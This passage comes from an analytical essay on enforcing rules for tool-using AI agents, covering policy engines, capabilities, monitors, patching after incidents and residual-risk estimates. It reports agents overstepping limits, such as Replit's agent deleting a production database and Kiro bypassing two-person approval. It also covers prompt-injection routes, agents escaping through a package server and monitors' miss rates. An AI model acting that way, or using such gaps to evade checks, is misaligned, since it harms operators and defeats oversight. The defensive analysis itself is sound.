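Other forbidden results depend on the order of the steps. Sapien addresses these with patterns of permitted calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) enforces the order while the model is still generating a call, so that the call complies. For leaks, information-flow rules like those of FORGE and Tether are often simpler than a list of forbidden sequences, because dividing the work into smaller steps doesn't remove the data's label. The company then also needs declassification, in which a trusted person or program checks the content and lowers its label. Otherwise, more and more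 of the company's data becomes impossible to send.

Rules that depend on what happened earlier in a run need a good record of it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded agent runs against five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as paying money or deleting data. One set of recordings, STAC, consists of attacks whose steps look harmless until the last one. The rules flagged that last step in 347 of 483 attacks, or 71.8%. In recordings of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs and 79.2% of the harmless banking runs.

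Most of these false alarms came from gaps in the recordings. AgentDojo doesn't record approvals, so a rule requiring approval for payments flags every payment. A list of risky keywords would have given the same results, so the test is weak evidence of how well the rules would work with proper records.

When a rule fired, it usually fired early enough to stop the harmful call. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before that call, and in another 17.7% one fired at the call itself, when an engine can still block it.

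Someone still has to foresee which totals and combinations matter, and over what period. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems. The total of a single order doesn't reveal a pattern across a hundred orders, and a rule that covers all orders has to distinguish that pattern from the normal orders of a busy week.

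### A route around the enforcement point

As agents gain tools, it becomes harder to ensure that every action passes through the enforcement point. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, an increasing share of which take actions.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) lists what has to pass through the monitor when several agents work together: tool calls, messages between agents, writes to shared memory, the creation of new agents and calls to outside services. It pairs the monitor with network rules that stop agents from opening their own connections. *Agentao* (2026) similarly backs its permission rules with a sandbox that restricts shell commands and file access.

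Keeping credentials away from the agent makes routes around the gateway less useful. If only the gateway holds the key to the payment service, an agent that reaches the service directly can't pay anyone. The company can test the agent's isolation by switching off the gateway in a test environment and checking whether the agent can still reach anything.

That test won't find a permitted service that forwards requests. OpenAI's package server was one, and a mail server or shared folder could be too. The company also has to check what each permitted destination can reach.

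### False facts

Even if every call goes through the engine, a rule can fail because its input is false. For example, the 90-day refund rule can fail if the order date is false.

A company can look up an order date in its own records, but many rules depend on where a value came from, and an attacker may be able to falsify that history. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules on the source of a payee or recipient. A single planted line in the record defeated a naive version of the check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They then tied each value's provenance to the lookup that produced it, which stopped the attack without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

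Some facts exist only in text, so a program has to interpret them before a rule can use them. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) turns a safety requirement into code and uses verification software to prove that the code satisfies stated conditions. However, a language model fills in the code's inputs when the agent proposes an action, and the proof can't guarantee that those inputs are true.

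### ActGov: a model reports facts and rules decide

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, accept that a model has to interpret text, but restrict what it can report. For each proposed call, ActGov fills in a fixed set of records of three kinds:

- Ordinary software computes some records from the call and the log, such as whether the action sends data out.
- A language model chooses others from a short list. For the source of a recipient's address, the choices include the user's request, a trusted document, untrusted injected content, the model's own invention and "unknown".
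- Software combines these into further records, such as whether a web address belongs to a trusted document.

Fixed rules then make the decision. Suppose the support agent proposes to send the customer table to an address from a partner's email. Software records that the action sends data out, and the model reports that the address came from untrusted content. A rule denies any action that sends data to an address from such content. Another rule can require approval if the agent made up the address. An attacker who fools the model can make it report the wrong source, but the model has no option to allow the action, and all the other rules still apply.

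Because every record has a short list of possible values, software can check the whole rule set before anyone uses it. For each security requirement A, the solver Z3 searches for a record r and a decision v such that

r is possible, the rules give decision v for r, and v violates A

If no such pair exists, the rules satisfy the requirement for every possible record. If one does, it shows the rule writer what to repair. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and known attacks. People reviewed the final rules, and the team then froze them.

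AgentDyn, the harder of the two benchmarks, has tasks in which the agent must follow some instructions from third parties and ignore others. With four different models as the agent, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from 3.6–11.1% to 0.4–0.7%, or one or two of about 280 attacks. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. The following figures are for DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| Benchmark and rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
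|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, no defence | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn, rules developed on AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn, rules developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, no defence | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo, rules developed on AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, rules developed on AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |

With the right rules, ActGov reduced this agent's task completion rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. On AgentDyn, the reduction was smaller for the other three models, and zero for Qwen3.6-flash. Progent, which restricts tool calls with generated permissions, completed more AgentDojo tasks with DeepSeek (81.6%) and let through 0.8% of attacks, but it completed only 21.7% of tasks on AgentDyn.

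Rules developed for a different benchmark stopped every attack mainly because they stopped most of the agent's work. A company that gives its agent new kinds of tasks would therefore have to develop the rules again. Even the better results may be somewhat inflated, because the AgentDyn scores for runs without attacks appear to cover all 60 of the benchmark's user tasks, including some that were probably used to develop the rules.

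ActGov's weakest point is still the model that supplies the facts. The experiments don't measure how often it outputs the wrong value, and the benchmarks' attacks aren't designed to mislead it. If it wrongly labeled the partner's address as coming from the user, the rule on untrusted targets would not apply, even though Z3's proof would still hold.

### The confused deputy

An agent can use its authority for the wrong person even when every fact is true and every permission is valid. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no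 right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy considered having it reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. More general rules about opening files also caused trouble, because new permissions made previously secure programs insecure and new restrictions broke legitimate ones. The condition for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

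Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, so the compiler could not write to that file on the user's behalf.

An agent with broad access is in the compiler's position. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who may not see salaries asks an agent that can read the personnel database to list them. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of person or agent and resource. The agent is a confused deputy when

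(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

The engine can prevent this by requiring both pairs to be in R, so that the agent can do only what the user is also allowed to do.

Checking the user's permissions doesn't stop prompt injection when the user is allowed to do what the attacker wants. If an employee is allowed to email customer records, an attacker's text can make the agent email them on the attacker's behalf. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. The agent therefore needs permissions that fit the current task, and these may be much narrower than the user's.

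DelegateGuard issues such permissions as capabilities. Each one specifies its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and how far the holder may pass it on. An agent that delegates work can pass on no more authority than it has. Cancelling a capability also cancels everything derived from it. For example, an agent that formats the summary of a confidential contract may return the text only to the user. If someone has hidden an instruction in the contract to send the text to an outside site, the monitor denies the attempt.

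Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, in 45 attacked workflows. Leaks fell from 38 to 9, and the agents completed all 45 of the matching attack-free workflows. In one case, the model repeated a blocked transmission after receiving the monitor's denial, so the explanation alone was not enough to prevent another attempt.

A simple list of permitted destinations stops many of the same leaks as capabilities do. In ten tests, the destination was permitted but the task had been cancelled or the data were the wrong kind. The list allowed all ten actions, while DelegateGuard, which uses capabilities, allowed none.

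All nine remaining leaks came from code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a monitor ignores content and permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one containing a secret when the declared purpose, labels and destination are the same. A monitor that searched outgoing text for secrets stopped every leak in a similar test, but it also blocked four of five legitimate transmissions. A public destination therefore needs a check that can judge whether a given text may go there.

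DelegateGuard also depends on whoever grants the first capability. When the team added one unnecessary outside destination for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls for a chain of records that traces each agent's authority back to a person's grant. The company could then find out who added the destination, but only after the fact unless someone reviews grants before they take effect.

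### Changes to the rules, approvals or feedback

All these remedies work only if nobody can tamper with what the engine relies on. An agent that maintains software may be allowed to edit the folder that contains its own rules. The company should store the rules where the agent's account cannot write, and have the engine load only versions that a person has reviewed. The settings that turn enforcement on, the lists of approved recipients and the labels on data need the same protection. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* assumes that the model's memory, the code it writes and any agents it starts may all be hostile, and puts the monitor and its record of permissions beyond their reach.

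Write-protecting the rules doesn't help if a change to them goes through a legitimate update process. An agent might propose a new rule as part of a larger software update, and a hurried reviewer might accept it. Caper's approver looks for changes to security controls and for commands that set something up to run later. Cedar's analysis software can show the reviewer whether a change makes the rules more permissive.

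An attacker or the agent itself can write "the manager has approved this," so approvals should come from a separate system that identifies the person and records the exact action. Approval fatigue remains a risk. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve 93% of permission requests in Claude Code, though most of those requests may well have been harmless.

Attackers can also exploit systems that learn rules from feedback by submitting false reports that teach the system to permit something dangerous. Tests of VEPA with corrupted feedback did not rule out this risk. To limit it while ActGov's rules are being written, Zhang and colleagues let evidence from attacks remove or restrict a permission but never create one.

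A company that uses Cedar could apply a similar limit by letting the automatic process only add forbid rules, not edit existing ones. False feedback then couldn't give the agent new permissions, because a person would have to add those. An attacker could still use false reports to block legitimate work and make the agent useless.

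## Whether adding a rule after each incident can be enough

Suppose the company investigates every incident it finds and adds a sound rule each time. Software developers call the same habit patching, because they repair flaws as people discover them. The argument that patching will eventually make an agent safe enough has three steps:

1. Incidents fall into a limited number of kinds, and the same kinds recur.
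2. A rule added after an incident stops later incidents of its kind.
3. Each new rule therefore removes one kind, and the remaining risk shrinks.

### Whether incidents recur in kinds

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents involving AI agents into 12 failure modes. They also sampled 280 of the records their search had left out and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes. By the calculation used for replay, up to 12% of the missed incidents could still need a new mode. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 failures of systems built around language models into 23 modes, though some of these, such as endless retries, have little to do with what an agent is permitted to do.

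These categories are much broader than rules. One of the 12 modes, "boundary violation", covers agents that went beyond what their users understood they had delegated. Wang and colleagues describe two incidents from 2025 that show how much this category covers. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a change freeze. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, got around a two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Both agents exceeded their authority, but a rule against deleting databases during a freeze would not have stopped Kiro. A rule against exceeding one's authority would cover both incidents, but no policy engine can test whether an action breaks that rule.

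The argument for adding a rule after each incident holds only if incidents fall into kinds that are broad enough to recur and precise enough for a rule to match. Dai and Wang reduced 461 coding failures to 15 rules, which suggests that such kinds sometimes exist, although a model had to interpret those rules.

### Whether a rule stops its kind

Software security has a longer record of what happens after a flaw is fixed. Stone (2022), a member of Google's Project Zero team, reviewed the 18 zero-days found in the first half of 2022. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has fixed them. At least nine of the 18 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched.

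Some of the patches had failed because developers blocked the path that a demonstration attack took but left the underlying flaw, so attackers reached it by another path. A patch for Apple's iOS checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum. Two other patches had worked until a later change undid them.

Attackers often get in through flaws similar to ones that have already been patched. Variants of earlier vulnerabilities made up 25% of the zero-days known to have been exploited in 2020, according to Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), and 17 of 41 in 2022, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. These figures count successful attacks and leave out patches that held, so they don't show what share of patches failed.

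Stone recommends looking for the same mistake elsewhere before attackers do. For the company whose agent emailed out the customer table, that would mean checking every other tool that can send a file, such as the upload tool.

### How much risk remains

The company can estimate how often it will meet something its rules have never dealt with, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to the search for security flaws in software.

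Let N be the number of incidents so far and n₁ the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

If 12 of 40 incidents are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 12/40, or 0.30. The estimate treats one of the 40, chosen at random, as if it hadn't happened yet. There is a 12 in 40 chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 39.

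Forty incidents are too few for a precise estimate. If five other kinds have occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.51.

Even perfect rules against every kind seen so far would leave about 30% of the original risk, counting all incidents as equally serious. If the rules stop only a share s of the repeats, the remaining share is

0.30 + 0.70 × (1 − s)

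This comes to 0.37 if the rules stop 90% of repeats and 0.65 if they stop half. The result also depends on how the company defines a kind of incident. With narrower kinds, perhaps 25 of the 40 incidents would be the only ones of their kind, and the estimate would rise to 0.63. Broader kinds lower the estimate, but they also lower s, because a rule is less likely to catch every incident in a broad kind.

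The company has to count attempts that its rules blocked as well as incidents that got through. Otherwise, once the rules stop the familiar kinds, nearly every incident left in the count will be new, and the estimate will rise towards 1 even though the agent is becoming safer.

The calculation also assumes that each kind of incident stays about as likely as before. An attacker who adapts breaks this assumption by moving to whatever the rules don't cover. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences relied on prompts, model training and similar techniques, so the rate doesn't carry over to policy engines.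 But a rule set tested only on past incidents may likewise fail against attacks designed to get around it.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied whether the usual estimates of remaining risk are too high or too low for automated testing tools that learn from their own results. Such a tool becomes more likely to find a given bug as it runs, so the estimates were substantially too low. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing far too early. A company with persistent attackers should likewise expect its true figure to be above 0.30.

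New tools make new kinds of incident possible. *The CASE Framework* (2026) coded 62 agent failures from public databases and company reports. One category, which includes attacks passed from one agent to another, first appeared in 2024, when companies were beginning to run several agents together. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because only five of the 62 incidents date from 2023. Even if the category had been as common that year as it was later (7 of 57 incidents), there would have been about an even chance that none of the five belonged to it.

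A more capable model can also find routes that earlier ones couldn't. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) restricts the estimate to attackers whose resources and efficiency don't exceed the tester's. OpenAI's responders had not anticipated that its agents would find an unknown flaw in the rebuilt package server. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, all 12 modes occurred both among agents with little autonomy and among agents with a lot. The broad kinds therefore seem fairly stable, but some of the more autonomous agents harmed people who had never used them or did things that nobody could undo.

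The company can partly check its estimate against its own history by counting how many of the past year's incidents the rule set from a year ago would have blocked. Those incidents reflect any new tools, models and attackers that appeared during the year, but not those still to come.

### The case against patching

Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, attacked patching two decades before companies wrote rules for AI agents. Marcus Ranum, who had designed firewalls, put three habits at the top of the list:

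- **Default permit** is another name for default allow. Early network administrators blocked a few services they knew to be dangerous and let everything else through, so every new flaw in an unblocked service started another race with attackers.
- **Enumerating badness** means keeping a list of everything harmful. An antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. Listing the 30 and blocking the rest would take less work, and would also stop viruses that nobody had seen before.
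- **Penetrate and patch** means attacking a system, fixing whatever the attack reveals and starting again. If this worked, Ranum argued, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs, but people had gone on finding two or three a month for ten years. The mail programs Postfix and Qmail had very few. Their designers had divided them into compartments with separate permissions.

The essay is a polemic, and its evidence is weaker than its tone suggests. Microsoft kept adding code to Internet Explorer, so a steady supply of bugs doesn't prove that the patches failed. Developers may have introduced new flaws as fast as they removed old ones, which can also happen with an agent that keeps gaining tools. One rule can cover many related viruses, so stopping 75,000 of them doesn't require 75,000 rules. The comparison with 30 legitimate programs is stronger, but it depends on the list of legitimate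 programs being short.

Ranum's objections apply even if defenders notice every attack. Defenders also can't write a rule for an incident that nobody has noticed. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its agent had sent the police an invented tip, and an agent can keep repeating a mistake during such a delay. Unnoticed incidents are also missing from both N and n₁, so the 0.30 in the example doesn't account for them.

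Public records can't fill this gap. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent failures, attacks and vulnerabilities. They merged 115 duplicates, but warn that nobody can work out from the overlap between sources how many events were never found or disclosed. For that reason, they say the registry shouldn't be used to estimate how often agents fail or how well controls work.

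Even with perfect detection, a company that adds rules only after its own incidents will suffer each kind of incident at least once, so 50 kinds will mean at least 50 incidents. That may be acceptable when the incident is a mistaken refund of 150, but not when it is a leak of the customer table, because the company can't get the data back.

A company can avoid some first losses by learning from incidents reported elsewhere. In the registry, 285 of the 487 records come from researchers' demonstrations or reports of vulnerabilities, and only five of those involved harm. Each of the other 280 gave companies a chance to write a rule before the weakness was known to have hurt anyone.

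This works less well for mistakes that an agent makes without an attacker. The registry has 92 of these, and 87 had already caused harm, though harmless mistakes are probably less likely to become public. Tests may not give earlier warning of such mistakes either. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in the InjecAgent benchmark involve an attacker. The cases also cover only three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces, the parts of a system where problems can enter.

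### A refund agent and a coding agent

Default deny is the best reply to these objections because it blocks even kinds of action that nobody has imagined. The company has to list what the agent legitimately does instead of what could go wrong. How practical that is depends on the agent.

A refund agent might have three tools that look up an order, refund it, and send the customer a message from a fixed set. Its rules let it look up only the current customer's orders. Refunds must go to the original payment method and total less than 200 per order, and messages must go to the address on the order. Another rule stops all refunds once they reach 5,000 in a day. If enforcement works and the company's records are correct, no error or attack can cost more than 5,000 a day in refunds, even one nobody has thought of.

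Incidents still happen within those limits. A customer may lie about a broken parcel and receive 150. The company can then require a photograph or a returned item for similar claims, and it loses little before adding that rule. Patching works for this agent because other rules already limit the damage from kinds of incidents the company hasn't yet seen.

A general coding agent with a shell has no short list of legitimate actions, because it may need to install a package, run an unfamiliar build script or write and execute a new program. Default deny will block many of these, and users will respond by adding permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language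 such as Python, which permits nearly as much.

Even a careful allowlist can contain a mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu et al., 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, which ran a common network-testing command without asking for approval. Its developers had overlooked that the command could send confidential data to an outside server, and a planted instruction could make the agent use it that way. Removing the command from the allowlist prevents this particular leak, but restricting which outside systems the machine can contact, by any command, prevents many others as well.

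The coding agent's equivalent of the refund cap therefore has to come from the environment it runs in. The company can give it a copy of the project, no credentials for live systems and access to only a few network destinations. The agent can still ruin the copy, which the company can replace, or write harmful code into files it is allowed to edit, so someone has to review the code before the company uses it.

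| | Refund agent | Coding agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate actions | Few enough to list | Open-ended |
| Effect of default deny on unforeseen actions | Blocks them, with little loss of useful work | Blocks them, including many that the task needs |
| What limits the damage | Caps on refunds | An isolated copy, no live credentials, a restricted network |
| Incidents that remain | Undeserved refunds within the caps | Harmful changes to permitted files |
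| Use of a new rule | Tightens a condition | Closes one route while the team changes the surroundings |

Rules have uses besides prevention. After the leak of the customer table, an auditor may ask what the company changed, who decided it and whether the change was in force on a given day. The auditor can find all of those answers in a written rule and a log of decisions, while a model's judgement is harder to reconstruct. Christodorescu and colleagues add that tightening a rule set never reopens a route that an earlier rule closed, as long as the rules keep their meaning and the engine still enforces them. These are good reasons to keep writing rules after incidents, but a complete record of past decisions is not evidence that the rules will cover the next incident.

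### Rules, judgement or limited access

Most guardrails combine exact rules, a model's judgement and limits on access. Their designers disagree about which of these should carry the most weight.

| Position | Who defends it | Typical response to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rules first | Nguyen and colleagues | Add or revise a rule, after checking it for conflicts |
| Learned judgement first | Anthropic, for Claude Code | Give the reviewing model more information or better instructions |
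| System design that limits access | Christodorescu and colleagues | Remove the access that made the incident possible |

Nguyen and colleagues built VEPA to make decisions that people can inspect and reproduce, especially before an irreversible action. They accept that developers rarely know all their requirements before deployment, so VEPA keeps learning rules from feedback. Even with this approach, the most careful version of patching, the rules left some new events undecided, although those events came from the same benchmarks as the ones VEPA had learned from. If events came from a different source, the rules could leave more of them undecided.

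Anthropic argues for learned judgement on the grounds that a model can assess a command that no rule mentions. In August 2026 it announced that its reviewing model, Auto Mode, would become the default in Claude Code on several plans. To support the change, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task and replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% if they had seen 50 or more requests. Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

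The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The study also compares Auto Mode with tired human reviewers, not with a policy engine or a sandbox. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user.

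Improving a reviewing model after an incident can help against more attacks than adding a narrow rule. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, showed Anthropic a set of attacks that Auto Mode had missed, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the model more information about the systems it was protecting. In a second set, which Anthropic never saw, Auto Mode then caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second set also came from Apollo, so it doesn't show whether the improvement extends to attacks from other sources.

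In another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models running in Auto Mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without Auto Mode, so the evaluation can show little about how much Auto Mode helps. The attacks were also designed against an older model, so the results don't show how Auto Mode would cope with an attacker who adapted to it. Anthropic keeps some fixed permission rules in front of the model and advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

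Christodorescu and colleagues treat the model as untrusted, however well it behaves in tests. They want each agent to have only the access its task needs, every action to pass a check outside the model, and the system to track where information goes. They analysed eleven attacks on real agents and classified all eleven as failures to control the flow of information, and six of them also as cases of excessive access. Changing the design could therefore deal with attacks that would otherwise need many separate rules. But they chose the eleven attacks themselves, and they did not experimentally test their claim that better design could have prevented them.

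The main objection to this position is that a capable enough agent will break out of whatever confines it, as OpenAI's agents did. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that OpenAI's system didn't follow their principles, because the package server gave agents both a way out and a place to exchange messages. Their diagnosis is fair, but it makes the position hard to refute, since almost any escape will reveal a principle the builders broke. It matters more whether ordinary teams can build systems that follow the principles. Christodorescu and colleagues concede that this is difficult when isolation depends on large, general-purpose services, and they leave open how to turn a user's changing instructions into exact permissions.

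The choice between these positions matters a great deal for the coding agent but little for the refund agent, whose three tools and caps already give it exact rules and limited access. For the coding agent, a team that puts rules first would replace as much of the shell as possible with typed tools. A team that relies on judgement would keep the shell and have a model review each command. A team that puts system design first would also keep the shell, but isolate it so that a bad command can reach very little. Only the last approach limits the damage from an action that neither the rule writers nor the reviewing model recognised as dangerous, and it does so only while the isolation holds.
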